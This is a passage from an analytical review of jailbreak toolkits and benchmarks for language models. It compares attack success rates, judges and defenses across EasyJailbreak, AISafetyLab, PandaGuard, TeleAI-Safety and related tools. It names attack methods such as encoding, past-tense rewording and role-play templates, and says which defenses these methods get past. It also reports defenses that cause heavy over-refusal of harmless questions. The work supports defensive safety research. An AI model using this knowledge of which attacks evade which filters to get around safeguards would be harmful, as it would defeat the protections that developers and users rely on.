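Each recipe uses its own evaluator while it runs. GCG checks whether the answer starts with a particular agreeing phrase, and AutoDAN also checks for fixed phrases. GPTFuzzer, which mutates existing jailbreak templates, uses a trained classifier, and PAIR uses a score from a language model. After the attacks finished, Zhou and colleagues rejudged the results with GPT-4-turbo and a single set of instructions.

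Without this second step, the ASRs would not be comparable, because an attack with a lenient evaluator would appear to succeed more often. The common judge also reduces a problem that Mazeika and colleagues found in several earlier papers, which scored attacks with the same measure the attacks had optimized.

However, scoring every attack with the same judge doesn't undo the effects of the evaluator used during the search. For example, GCG might find a prompt that makes the model open with an agreeing phrase and then write something harmless. GCG's evaluator accepts the answer and the search can stop there, but GPT-4-turbo later marks it as a failure. With a better evaluator, the search might have continued and found a prompt that worked. GCG's average of 47% therefore reflects both its search method and its stopping rule. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites and disguises requests, may have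 had an advantage because it already used a prompted judge during the attack, which made it more likely to keep prompts that GPT-4-turbo would count as successful.

The number of attempts may also affect the scores. The JailBroken recipe applies a dozen alterations to a request, and Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether one success among them counted as a successful attack. If it did, JailBroken's 76% is hard to compare with the score of an attack that got a single try.

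### Do the claims about size and closed models hold up?

Zhou and colleagues concluded that larger models aren't necessarily safer. In both pairs they tested, the average attack success rate was higher against the 13-billion-parameter model than the 7-billion-parameter one, by about 5 percentage points for Llama 2 and 6 for Vicuna. Results for individual attacks were much less consistent. Of the 11 attacks on Llama 2, four did better against the larger model, five did worse and two did the same.

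Much of the increase comes from Cipher, which encodes the request. Its success rate rose with the larger model, from 61% to 90% on Llama 2 and from 28% to 76% on Vicuna, perhaps because larger models are better at reading the code. Without Cipher, the differences between the averages shrink to 3 and 2 points. The results support the weaker claim that the 13-billion-parameter models were no safer overall, but two pairs of models are too few to show that size makes a model less safe. The team left the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for later work, but HarmBench included it and found no clear effect of size.

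The second claim was that closed models are relatively more secure. Zhou and colleagues give average ASRs of 45% for the closed models and 66% for the open ones, although their individual scores put the open average at 67%. Only two models were closed, both from OpenAI. The two Llama 2 models, which are open, averaged 34%, lower than the closed models' average, while the other six open models averaged 78%. The team acknowledged that Llama 2 was about as secure as GPT-4. The difference seems to depend more on how heavily developers invested in safety training than on whether their models were open or closed.

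GCG requires gradients, which OpenAI doesn't provide, yet the results include GCG scores of 12% for GPT-3.5 and 0% for GPT-4. The testers may have computed the attack strings on an open model and replayed them on the closed ones, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023. That team reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4 by trying several strings and counting a success if any of them worked. Excluding GCG narrows the gap between closed and open models from 22 points to 19, so the gap doesn't depend on this one attack.

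More recent results give less support to the claim, because whether a model was closed was a poor guide to its ASR. Wang and colleagues ran nine of the same 11 attacks in 2026, with different requests and a different judge. The average ASR was 74% for Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40% for Meta's downloadable Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are also closed, did far better, at 14% and 5%.

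### How it differs from HarmBench

HarmBench is a fixed test for comparing attacks and models, whereas EasyJailbreak is mainly a kit for building attacks. They share only GCG, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN. HarmBench also has attacks that use images and several older gradient methods, but it has none of EasyJailbreak's encoding attacks. This probably makes Llama 2 look safer on HarmBench, since CodeChameleon (80%) and Cipher (61%) were the most successful attacks on Llama 2 7B in EasyJailbreak's benchmark.

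Even the attacks they share produced very different scores. On Llama 2 7B, the ASRs were:

| Attack | EasyJailbreak | HarmBench, plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 46% | 34.5% |
| PAIR | 27% | 7.5% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 0.5% |

AutoDAN looks like a serious threat to Llama 2 in one benchmark and almost harmless in the other. The benchmarks use different requests and judges, and may also use different attack code and settings, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

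Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo as their judge. It was the most accurate of the five they tried on 400 labeled answers, but its owner could change or withdraw it. Mazeika and colleagues avoided commercial judges for that reason.

### Upkeep and use up to 2026

Development slowed soon after the release. Safety CLI, which checks Python packages for security problems, lists three versions. The first was 0.1.1, the second corrected inconsistent names that had made some scripts fail, and the third, 0.1.3, added three contributions from outside the team. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the code was last changed on March 27, 2025, and that August the project had 699 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), 61 copies and 16 open issues.

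By November 2025 the project had 749 stars, 26 of them from the previous month, according to SourcePulse's *EasyJailbreak by EasyJailbreak*. Users had opened two new issues that month, but SourcePulse rated the maintainers' responsiveness "Inactive." The toolkit still had its original 12 recipes, all based on attacks from 2023 and early 2024. Researchers can use it to rerun those attacks or build new ones, but a model that resists all 12 may still be vulnerable to newer methods.

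The paper appears to have no conference version, and the project's citation instructions refer only to the 2024 preprint. Later developers still treat EasyJailbreak as a standard point of comparison, and Wang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both discuss it in their 2026 papers. Fang and colleagues argue that such toolkits fall behind because an engineer has to add each new attack by hand, often weeks or months after its publication. Their AI agents took an average of 28 minutes per attack.

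## AISafetyLab, PandaGuard and TeleAI-Safety: toolkits that test defenses

EasyJailbreak has no step at which a defense could act. In 2025 three Chinese teams released toolkits with such a step: AISafetyLab in February, PandaGuard in May and TeleAI-Safety in December. JailbreakBench had included five defenses ten months before AISafetyLab, but users had to supply the attack code. Zhang and colleagues believed that AISafetyLab was the first toolkit to bring together a range of defenses.

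### Where a defense acts in AISafetyLab

AISafetyLab has separate modules for attacks, defenses and judging, and four more for model loading, data loading, helper functions and logging. The attack module works much like EasyJailbreak's loop and has 13 attacks: one white-box, three gray-box and nine black-box.

Thirteen of the 16 defenses act while the model is in use. Zhang and colleagues sort them into three stages, and the software requires different inputs and outputs at each stage.

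| Stage | The defense receives | The defense returns | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model answers | The user's message | A new message and a decision on whether to reject it | Perplexity filter, Self-Reminder, Prompt Guard, Goal Prioritization, paraphrasing, in-context defense |
| While the model answers | The model and the messages | An answer | SmoothLLM, SafeDecoding, DRO, Erase-and-Check, RA-LLM |
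| After the model answers | The answer | A checked or corrected answer | Self-Evaluation, Aligner |

Prompt Guard is Meta's classifier for malicious prompts. Goal Prioritization instructs the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, and in-context defense shows it examples of refusals. SafeDecoding shifts the probabilities of the next word, and DRO tunes a numerical representation of a safety instruction. RA-LLM deletes random parts of the request and checks whether the model's response stays the same. Aligner is a small second model that corrects the original model's answer.

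These inputs and outputs probably explain why AISafetyLab classifies SmoothLLM as a change during generation, even though SmoothLLM alters the request. It has to query the model several times and compare the answers, which it couldn't do if it received only the message.

Users can stack defenses by giving the software a list of them. Defenses that act before the model are the easiest to combine, because each returns a message that the next can take as input. Two methods that each produce the answer themselves are presumably harder to combine. Stacking can also cause more harmless requests to be rejected. If one filter wrongly rejects 5% of them and another rejects 10%, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will reject 14.5%. The published experiments test each defense alone, so they don't show whether the benefits of a stack would justify the extra rejections.

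The other three defenses train the model further. Safety-Tuning adds examples of safe answers to ordinary training, Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Safe Unlearning is meant to remove harmful knowledge from the model. Zhang and colleagues used about 1,000 training examples for each method, which makes the comparison more even but may favor methods that need little data.

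AISafetyLab has seven judges: two rule-based, four classifiers and one prompted judge with a choice of four sets of instructions. One rule-based judge counts an answer as a jailbreak unless it contains a refusal phrase, while the other counts it as safe unless it opens by agreeing. The two can therefore give opposite verdicts on an answer that begins with neither an apology nor an agreement, such as a story. A separate scorer measures over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound suspicious.

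### PandaGuard's objective

PandaGuard covers much of the same ground but treats attackers, defenders, target models and judges as four interchangeable parts. Shen and colleagues express the aim of the whole system in one formula:

$$\min_{\mathcal{M},\,\mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathbf{P},\;P'=\mathcal{A}(P)}\big[\,\mathcal{J}\big(\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{M},P')\big)\,\big]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

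- *P* is one harmful request from the test set **P**, and *P′* is the version that the attacker 𝒜 makes of it.
- ℳ is the target model, and 𝒟 is the defense. 𝒟(ℳ, *P′*) is the final response after the defense has acted on the model's input or output.
- 𝒥 is the judge. It returns 0 or 1, or a score between them for a partial success.
- 𝔼 is the average over the requests in the test set.
- "min" states the goal, which is to find the model and defense that make this average as low as possible.

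If the judge returns only 0 or 1, the average is the attack success rate (ASR). Shen and colleagues use the formula mainly to define what they measure, and leave the minimizing to people who build models and defenses.

The formula treats the attacker as fixed, so a defense can score well by stopping one known attack. A stricter objective would minimize the success of the best attack anyone could design against that defense. The formula also has no term for usefulness, so a system that refuses everything would reach the minimum. PandaBench therefore also records how many tokens each defense uses and how well the defended model does on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions. The formula also leaves the original request out of the judge's input, but the software includes it.

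In PandaGuard's code, every attacker has an attack function, every defender has a defense function and every judge has a judging function. A configuration file lists the parts and their settings, so a user can replace one part without changing the others. PandaGuard can also run a defended model as a chat program or an online service, so a company could test a defense and deploy it with the same software.

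### One assistant model for every method

PandaBench leaves out three of PandaGuard's 12 defenses, possibly including Jailbreak Antidote, which adjusts a model's internal state and so can't run on a model available only through a company's API. Testing every combination of 49 models, 19 attacks and ten conditions (nine defenses and no defense) on the 100 requests would require 931,000 answers, before any judging. Shen and colleagues report that their experiments used about 3 billion tokens.

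Every attack and defense that needs an assistant model uses Llama-3.1-8B, so that no attack appears better only because its inventors used a stronger assistant. Shen and colleagues overstate the effect of this when they write that the remaining differences come solely from the design of the methods. If an 8-billion-parameter model writes attacks poorly, that will hurt PAIR, which depends on the assistant to rewrite its prompts, more than a hand-written template, which needs no assistant. The same applies to defenses, since paraphrasing needs an assistant and a perplexity filter involves no rewriting. HarmBench's use of Mixtral 8x7B as a shared assistant has the same drawback.

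Using the same assistant for every method therefore tests them fairly, but only with Llama-3.1-8B. A company worried about well-funded attackers would want to repeat the test with a stronger model.

### TeleAI-Safety: more defenses, tested on one model

TeleAI-Safety has 29 defenses, the most of the three toolkits. Chen and colleagues classify nine as inspecting or changing the request, three as checking the answer, 12 as acting inside the model or on its instructions while it runs, and five as involving further training. Many of the defenses that AISafetyLab lacks use the model's internals. For example, Gradient Cuff and GradSafe check a model's gradients for patterns that harmful requests produce, and JBShield weakens internal signals associated with jailbreaks.

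TeleAI-Safety has separate scripts for attack, defense and evaluation. The attack script reads a configuration file and saves its prompts and the model's answers. The defense script then reads two more files, one with the defense's settings and one with the location of the saved attack data. The evaluation script scores the results. Keeping the steps separate saves computing time because the user can try many defenses on one set of attack prompts.

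It also suggests that the attacks searched for prompts that worked on the undefended model and could not adjust to the defense. AISafetyLab's usage examples likewise pass a finished attack prompt to the defended model. If the published results were produced this way, they are only a lower bound, like those from JailbreakBench's replayed prompts.

Chen and colleagues tested how well 14 models, nine closed and five open, resist attacks. The results for closed models omit four of the 19 attacks, including GCG, which needs gradients. They tested all 29 defenses on only one model, Vicuna-7B, which is also the only model in the AISafetyLab experiments. Vicuna's weak safety training makes it easy to see what a defense adds, but a defense that helps Vicuna may add little to a model that already refuses most attacks. Of the three teams, only Shen and colleagues tested defenses on many models.

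Chen and colleagues say that their benchmark quantifies trade-offs between safety and usefulness. However, they report only attack success rates, not over-refusal or the quality of ordinary answers.

### The 342 requests and their 12 categories

AISafetyLab and PandaBench took their harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench respectively. Chen and colleagues compiled a new test set, though they didn't write it from scratch. They pooled requests from HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and GuidedBench, a test set whose filtering method inspired their own. They then kept the requests that met three conditions:

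- **Baseline refusal.** Well-aligned models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 consistently refuse the request in its plain form.
- **Clear intent.** The request asks directly for harmful content, without a role-play or a complicated scenario.
- **Authenticity.** The request resembles something a malicious user might really ask. The team tried to avoid requests that are harmful only because someone has put a word like "illegally" in front of an innocent question.

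They then sorted the requests into 12 risk categories and removed near-duplicates within each one. This deals with two of the complaints about AdvBench, its repetition and its artificial wording.

The first condition removes borderline requests, so the test set doesn't measure how a model handles them. It may also favor OpenAI and Anthropic, which made six of the 14 tested models, because their older models helped decide which requests to keep. A model from another company, with a different policy, might answer some of the plain requests without any attack.

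The 12 categories draw on China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 on the security of generative AI services, its interim measures for managing such services, and its Cybersecurity Law. Chen and colleagues also checked the categories against international lists, including the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs, a list of security risks in applications built on language models, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. Both mainly cover how systems fail or come under attack, so they probably helped more with a category like cybersecurity than with pornography or harm to minors.

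JailbreakBench's ten categories follow OpenAI's usage policies instead. The two lists still overlap heavily, as this rough matching by name shows.

| TeleAI-Safety | Closest category in JailbreakBench |
|---|---|
| Insults and discrimination | Harassment |
| Cybersecurity | Malware |
| Violence and terrorism; personal safety | Physical harm |
| Commercial violations | Economic harm; fraud |
| Content fabrication | Disinformation |
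| Pornographic content | Sexual content |
| Information theft | Privacy |
| Medical risk | Tailored expert advice (in part) |
| Political risk | Government decision-making (loosely) |
| Intellectual property | No separate category |
| Harm to minors | No separate category |

The Chinese standard probably influenced the labels more than the requests. Three of the four source collections came from American or European teams, and the HarmBench and JailbreakBench teams had worked from the policies of American AI companies. The baseline condition then removed any request that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 would answer, which probably removed questions about political topics that Chinese rules restrict but American models discuss freely. A high score on "political risk" is therefore weak evidence that a model complies with Chinese law.

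TeleAI-Safety also weights categories differently from JailbreakBench, which has ten requests in each. It has more requests about violence and terrorism and about commercial violations than about most other subjects. An attack that works better on those subjects than on others will get a higher overall ASR in TeleAI-Safety, even if its success rate in each category is the same in both tests.

### Six tools compared

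The table below shows what each team released or used in its first published tests. The figures come from each tool's own paper, except the count of EasyJailbreak's judges, which comes from Shen and colleagues.

| Tool | Attacks | Defenses | Judges | Models tested | Harmful requests | Main judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18 | 1, trained into the model | 3 | 33 | 510 | Llama 2 13B, trained for the task |
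| JailbreakBench | 4 in the published tests | 5 | 6 compared, 1 adopted | 4 | 100 | Llama 3 70B with instructions |
| EasyJailbreak | 12 | 0 | 7 | 10 | From AdvBench, number not stated | GPT-4-turbo with instructions |
| AISafetyLab | 13 | 16 | 7 | 1 | 50 from HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 |
| PandaGuard | 19 | 12, of which 9 in PandaBench | 4 | 49 | 100 from JailbreakBench | GPT-4o with instructions |
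| TeleAI-Safety | 19 | 29 | 19 | 14 | 342 | Average of all 19 |

For the last entry, Chen and colleagues name no main judge, but the success rates they give for Vicuna-7B match the averages over their 19 judges, and they probably scored the other models the same way. When scores are averaged this way, an ASR of 50% can mean that every judge accepted half of the answers, or that half of the judges accepted all of them.

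The attack counts are less comparable than they look, because each team decides what to count as one method. Shen and colleagues name 17 of PandaGuard's 19 attacks. Five of these are role-play templates from a single website, and two are variants of one method that rewrites the request in the past or future tense. EasyJailbreak counts a dozen alterations as a single attack, JailBroken. In their comparison of toolkits, Wang and colleagues count only attacks from peer-reviewed papers and treat variants as one method. At most 11 of PandaGuard's 17 named attacks would count under that rule.

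The same problem applies to judges. Eleven of the 19 in TeleAI-Safety are general language models, such as GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi, prompted to act as judges. AISafetyLab counts its prompted judge once, although users can run it with different models and four sets of instructions. TeleAI-Safety does offer a wider choice of ready-made judges, but comparing 19 with seven overstates the difference in kind.

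Papers that introduce a new toolkit also tend to include a table in which the new toolkit looks best, and some of these tables contain mistakes:

- Chen and colleagues mark PandaGuard as having no evaluation methods. It has four judges, and their own introduction says only that its range is narrow.
- They also mark HarmBench, AISafetyLab and PandaGuard as having no methods of their own. All three have some.
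- Shen and colleagues credit HarmBench with no defenses, which leaves out R2D2. That is reasonable if the column covers only external defenses, but they include trained-in defenses when they count AISafetyLab's 16.
- Wang and colleagues give EasyJailbreak 11 attacks and Shen and colleagues give it 12. EasyJailbreak's own paper uses both numbers.

Chen and colleagues also describe their own work inconsistently. They report 14 models in most places but 17 in the conclusion, and in one passage they describe 19 established attacks plus one of their own. The results cover 14 models and 19 attacks, one of which is theirs.

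### Builders who test their own methods

Every team in the table included something that its own members had invented. Members of Tsinghua's AISafetyLab team had developed the defenses Goal Prioritization and Safe Unlearning and the judge ShieldLM. PandaGuard contains its authors' Jailbreak Antidote and the attack Overload, which burdens the model with an extra task. TeleAI-Safety adds Morpheus, an attack that adapts its strategy over several turns, and RADAR, a judge in which several AI agents debate whether an answer is harmful. The HarmBench team tested its own R2D2, and several of the EasyJailbreak authors had worked on CodeChameleon. JailbreakBench's authors include the inventors of PAIR and SmoothLLM. The practice is therefore normal in this field, wherever a toolkit comes from.

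Toolkit builders can't easily avoid evaluating their own methods, because they have often invented attacks and defenses themselves, and leaving these out would make a toolkit less complete. A team can favor its own method without meaning to. It knows which settings suit the method, notices quickly when its own code produces odd results, and may have developed the method on requests or models similar to those in the evaluation.

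Morpheus had the highest attack success rate on seven of the nine closed models in Chen and colleagues' tests. That may be because it adapts over several turns, which also worked well for other attacks in Wang and colleagues' experiments. But Chen and colleagues cite an anonymous conference submission for the method, so there was little independent evidence at the time to compare with their results.

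Goal Prioritization allows a better check because a second team has tested it. The AISafetyLab and TeleAI-Safety experiments both used Vicuna-7B and have 12 attacks in common. Over those 12, Goal Prioritization had an average ASR of 11% in the AISafetyLab test, which its inventors ran, and 22% in the TeleAI-Safety test. RA-LLM, which came from neither team, had 12% and 13%. These results are consistent with inventors getting better results from their own method, but two defenses are too few to establish that. The two tests also used different requests and judges, and either difference could have affected Goal Prioritization more than RA-LLM.

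Some evidence points the other way. Zhang and colleagues had ShieldLM available but chose Meta's Llama Guard 3 to judge their experiments, so their own judge did not score their defenses. The HarmBench team published results in which TAP defeated the team's own defense, R2D2, on three out of four requests. A team's good result for its own method deserves more confidence once another team has reproduced it with its own code, and toolkits make that much easier by putting the method in a form others can run.

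### From text to images

All three toolkits handle only text, though their teams planned to extend them to other kinds of input. An attacker can hide part of a request in a picture, for example as words that the model reads, and a defense that inspects only the text may miss it. Two later projects cover such attacks, but only one includes defenses.

OpenRT, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has 37 attacks, ten of which use images. Wang and colleagues divide the software into models, datasets, attacks, judges and evaluators, with a central program that runs many tests at once. Like EasyJailbreak, it has no component for defenses, but it is larger and faster. The researchers say they evaluated all 37 attacks without access to the models' internals. Their results for models that accept images cover 35 attacks, leaving out the two white-box ones.

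*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extends the attack-and-defense design to images, with 13 attacks and 15 defenses. The project leader works at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and seven of the nine institutions on the paper are Chinese, so the toolkit is more a joint product than a purely Chinese one. The team had language models write requests in 50 risk categories and an image model draw a picture for the key words in each request.

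Its scoring is also more detailed than that of the text toolkits. Each answer receives a score from 1 to 10 for the harm it could cause, and separate scores from 1 to 5 for how well it does what the user asked and how much detail it gives. An attack counts as successful only if all three scores are at least 3. The grandmother's story about ginger biscuits would probably score below 3 on both doing what the user asked and detail.

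Jia and colleagues say they tested 18 models, but their description of the experiments lists ten. They tested each defense on only one model, running 13 on GPT-4o and the other two on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model. These tests used only four of the 13 attacks.

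## Which defenses rank highest when every attack meets every defense

In an attack-defense grid, a tester runs every attack against every defense, so all the defenses face the same attacks, requests and judge. AISafetyLab, PandaBench and TeleAI-Safety each include one. The top-ranked defense differs between grids, and even within one grid the best choice depends on what a user needs besides a low attack success rate (ASR).

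### The AISafetyLab ranking, with and without over-refusal

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 attacks against 16 defenses on Vicuna-7B, using 50 HarmBench requests and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, with questions such as how to kill a Python process.

| Defense | Average ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | 10.2% | 17.6% |
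| RA-LLM ("Robust Aligned") | 11.8% | 93.2% |
| Self-Evaluation | 12.9% | 29.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 21.3% | 17.6% |
| Erase-and-Check | 23.1% | 99.6% |
| Aligner | 26.5% | 8.0% |
| In-context defense | 29.1% | 13.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 31.3% | 14.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 35.1% | 5.2% |
| Paraphrasing | 37.9% | 3.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 43.5% | 22.0% |
| DRO | 43.8% | 16.8% |
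| Safe RLHF | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Safety-Tuning | 56.8% | 6.4% |

The top three defenses by ASR alone are Prompt Guard, Goal Prioritization and RA-LLM. Suppose a company rejects any defense with which the model refuses more than 15% of harmless questions. Half of the 16 defenses drop out, including Goal Prioritization and RA-LLM, and Aligner moves from eighth place to second. Aligner's ASR is 26.5%, more than twice Goal Prioritization's.

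The 15% limit is arbitrary, and raising it to 18% puts Goal Prioritization back in second place. Nearly all the published over-refusal rates are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests that the test used 250 questions. With that many questions, Goal Prioritization's rate of 17.6% has a margin of error of almost 5 percentage points, so it might pass the 15% limit on another set of similar questions.

Another way to compare the defenses, without a limit, is to remove any defense that another one beats on one measure and at least equals on the other. This leaves only Prompt Guard and paraphrasing. Excluding Prompt Guard from the comparison leaves Goal Prioritization, Aligner, the perplexity filter and paraphrasing, in order of decreasing protection and decreasing over-refusal. RA-LLM isn't among them because Goal Prioritization has a lower ASR and far fewer refusals.

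Prompt Guard's perfect score warrants some caution because the classifier looks for text resembling an attack, and XSTest mostly contains short, plain questions. A filter that blocked all role-play, coded text and rare languages could score well on both measures and still block legitimate requests from novelists and translators. Testing for this would require harmless requests in the same forms as the attacks.

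### How the attack list changes the order

The perplexity filter and SafeDecoding have similar averages over all 13 attacks (35.1% and 31.3%), but they stop different attacks. The table shows eight of these attacks. SAA combines a hand-written template with a string found by random search, and DeepInception is the story-based attack whose recorded successes often contained nothing harmful.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | SafeDecoding |
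|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2% | 32% |
| GPTFuzzer | 4% | 42% |
| ReNeLLM | 2% | 24% |
| SAA | 0% | 22% |
| **Average of these four** | **2%** | **30%** |
| PAIR | 64% | 30% |
| TAP | 66% | 16% |
| DeepInception | 70% | 60% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 66% |
| **Average of these four** | **72.5%** | **43%** |

A paper that tested only GCG, GPTFuzzer, ReNeLLM and SAA would report that the perplexity filter stops nearly every attack and that SafeDecoding is mediocre. If it tested only PAIR, TAP, DeepInception and AutoDAN instead, SafeDecoding would easily rank first. Either selection would look normal, since all eight attacks are well known.

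Zhang and colleagues say that the perplexity filter and Erase-and-Check work only against attacks with unreadable prompts. That fits GCG and SAA, but GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM mostly produce readable text, and Erase-and-Check also held DeepInception to 2%. The perplexity filter did much worse against ReNeLLM in the other two grids. In TeleAI-Safety it reduced the ASR only from 47% to 34%, and in PandaBench the ASR was slightly higher with the filter (19%) than without it (17%). The filter's 2% against ReNeLLM in AISafetyLab may therefore reflect a strict threshold or a particular version of the attack.

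A single attack can also skew a defense's average. AutoDAN succeeded on 74% of requests despite Goal Prioritization and accounts for more than half of that defense's average, which would be 4.9% without it. Self-Evaluation, in which the model checks its own answer, stopped AutoDAN completely but let DeepInception succeed on 42% of requests. If all of DeepInception's successes were harmless stories, Self-Evaluation's average would fall from 12.9% to 9.7%, slightly below Goal Prioritization's.

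Some defenses made particular attacks more successful. In-context defense raised the attack success rate of the Jailbroken attack from 46% to 72%, and SmoothLLM raised PAIR's from 64% to 82%.

Adding defenses also changes the ranking of the attacks. Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 82% of requests and Jailbroken on 46%. Averaged over the 16 defenses, GCG succeeded on 18.4% and Jailbroken on 37.6%. A company that defends its model would learn little from a list of the strongest attacks on undefended models.

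### PandaBench: protection, cost and answer quality

The PandaBench scores are averages over 49 models. The judge, GPT-4o, rates each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a successful jailbreak, so a 9 is a failed attack even if the answer gives away most of what the attacker wanted. This is one reason the average ASR without a defense is only 12%, about a fifth of the figure in AISafetyLab.

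Paraphrasing had the lowest average ASR, at 4%. Semantic SmoothLLM, which rewords several copies of the request instead of changing characters, and Self-Defense, in which the model inspects its own answer, both averaged 5%. Goal Prioritization and Self-Reminder averaged 6%, SmoothLLM 9%, in-context defense 10%, and RPO, which appends an optimized safety text to the request, 11%. The perplexity filter averaged 12%, almost the same as no defense. It stopped GCG but hardly affected most other attacks.

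The PandaBench team also measured two drawbacks of using defenses. The first was token use, which determines much of the price of running a model. SmoothLLM used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model, presumably because it needs an answer to each altered copy of the request. For comparison, the team estimated the cost of asking a judge model to check every finished answer. A defense that costs more than such a check should also protect better.

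Some defenses also reduced answer quality by up to 25% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. This is probably a relative loss, not 25 percentage points, because the win rates in the team's chart range from roughly 30% to 50%. Self-Defense protected well but noticeably lowered quality, while the perplexity filter preserved quality but offered little protection. The team considers paraphrasing a practical compromise.

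PandaBench measures answer quality with AlpacaEval, and AISafetyLab measures over-refusal on suspicious-sounding questions with XSTest. A model that scores well on AlpacaEval might still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, and XSTest wouldn't detect a defense that made answers vaguer. Neither framework measures both, so a user who cares about over-refusal and answer quality has to combine results from different experiments.

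The best defense also varied by model. The ASR was lower with paraphrasing than with Goal Prioritization on 26 of the 49 models, higher on 15 and equal on the other eight (after rounding to whole percentages). On Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, the ASR was 10% without a defense, 5% with paraphrasing and 0% with Goal Prioritization. On the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it was 14% without a defense, 3% with paraphrasing and 17% with Goal Prioritization.

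Goal Prioritization is a written instruction, so it may help only models that follow instructions well enough. That can't fully explain the results, because DeepSeek-R1, another large model, also did much better with paraphrasing (2%) than with Goal Prioritization (11%).

The PandaBench team concluded that malware, fraud and privacy requests are harder to defend against, because their ASRs remained relatively high with defenses in place. But the defenses reduced the ASR by a similar proportion, 35% to 40%, in all ten categories, so the ASRs for those three remained high mostly because they were already high without defenses.

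### TeleAI-Safety: 29 defenses on Vicuna

Chen and colleagues published a score for each combination of 19 attacks and 29 defenses, but they don't name the judge. Without a defense, Vicuna's average attack success rate (ASR) was 51%. The following averages can be calculated from the published scores.

| Defense | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| RA-LLM | 12.7% |
| In-context defense | 14.8% |
| Backdoor Alignment | 16.4% |
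| GuardReasoner | 16.5% |
| Aligner | 17.8% |
| … | … |
| RAIN | 33.6% |
| RePE | 34.1% |
| Layer-AdvPatcher | 38.2% |

Backdoor Alignment trains the model to behave safely when its input contains a hidden trigger, and GuardReasoner reasons step by step about whether an answer is unsafe. RAIN lets the model go back and rewrite text it rates as harmful, RePE adjusts the model's internal signals, and Layer-AdvPatcher retrains the layers that tend to produce affirmative answers.

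RA-LLM ranks first, but with it Vicuna refused 93.2% of harmless questions in AISafetyLab. TeleAI-Safety has no over-refusal score for RA-LLM, but if its version refuses as often, it is useless for most products. In-context defense is a safer choice on this evidence, with an over-refusal rate of 13.2% in AISafetyLab.

The three defenses that check finished answers had the lowest average ASR of any family, 19.9%, compared with 22.5% for the nine that inspect or change the request. The 12 that act inside the model or on its instructions and the five that retrain it both averaged about 27%. Averages vary more within a family than between families. Among the defenses that act on the request, for example, they range from 12.7% to 27.5%, so where a defense acts does little to predict how well it works.

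Rewriting a request in the past tense, as if asking about history, was one of the simplest attacks and one of the hardest to stop. With no defense, it succeeded on 54% of requests, and none of the 29 defenses got that below 35%. The rewritten request has no strange characters, role-play or code, so a filter has little to detect.

Chen and colleagues describe a "generalization crisis", in which defenses stop some attacks and fail against others. In their results, for example, the perplexity filter held GCG to a 3% success rate but let their own multi-turn attack, Morpheus, succeed on 55% of requests. They understate their case by citing 33% for Morpheus, which is the figure for another attack, Overload.

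The Vicuna grids in AISafetyLab and TeleAI-Safety share 13 defenses, and their rankings agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). In-context defense ranks seventh of the 13 in AISafetyLab and second in TeleAI-Safety, while SafeDecoding ranks eighth in AISafetyLab and last in TeleAI-Safety.

Attacks on Prompt Guard succeed 21.6% of the time on average in TeleAI-Safety, compared with 0% in AISafetyLab. The different attack lists can't fully explain this gap, because the results also differ for attacks that both teams used. SAA, which TeleAI-Safety lists as LAA, succeeded against Prompt Guard on 0% of requests in AISafetyLab and 69% in TeleAI-Safety. Against the perplexity filter, its success rates were 0% and 63%. Different thresholds or ways of handling long prompts might explain such gaps.

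### Paraphrasing: first in one grid, near the bottom in two

The paraphrasing defense uses an assistant model to rewrite the request before the target model reads it, to try to remove the exact wording an attack depends on. It ranked first of nine defenses in PandaBench, 12th of 16 in AISafetyLab and joint 20th of 29 in TeleAI-Safety. Chen and colleagues single it out as having limited effect, although attacks succeeded more often on average against eight of their other defenses.

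Six defenses appear in all three grids:

| Defense | AISafetyLab | PandaBench | TeleAI-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 12% | 50.7% |
| Goal Prioritization | 10.2% | 6% | 23.9% |
| Self-Reminder | 21.3% | 6% | 23.1% |
| In-context defense | 29.1% | 10% | 14.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 35.1% | 12% | 27.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 37.9% | 4% | 27.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 43.5% | 9% | 22.7% |

The experiments differ in almost every respect:

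| | AISafetyLab | PandaBench | TeleAI-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Vicuna-7B | 49 models, not including Vicuna | Vicuna-7B |
| Harmful requests | 50 from HarmBench | 100 from JailbreakBench | 342 from four collections |
| Attacks | 13 | 19 | 19 |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o, success only at 10 out of 10 | Not named for this grid |

The attack list explains part of the disagreement. PandaBench includes five role-play templates from one website, and paraphrasing works very well against them. It cut one template's ASR from 23% to 4% and another's from 15% to 0%, but it only reduced the past-tense attack from 20% to 15% and PAIR from 8% to 7%. Similarly, in AISafetyLab, paraphrasing cut GPTFuzzer, which mutates such templates, from 88% to 14%, but PAIR's rate was 64% without paraphrasing and 66% with it. Paraphrasing stops the same kinds of attacks in both benchmarks, but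 PandaBench includes more of them.

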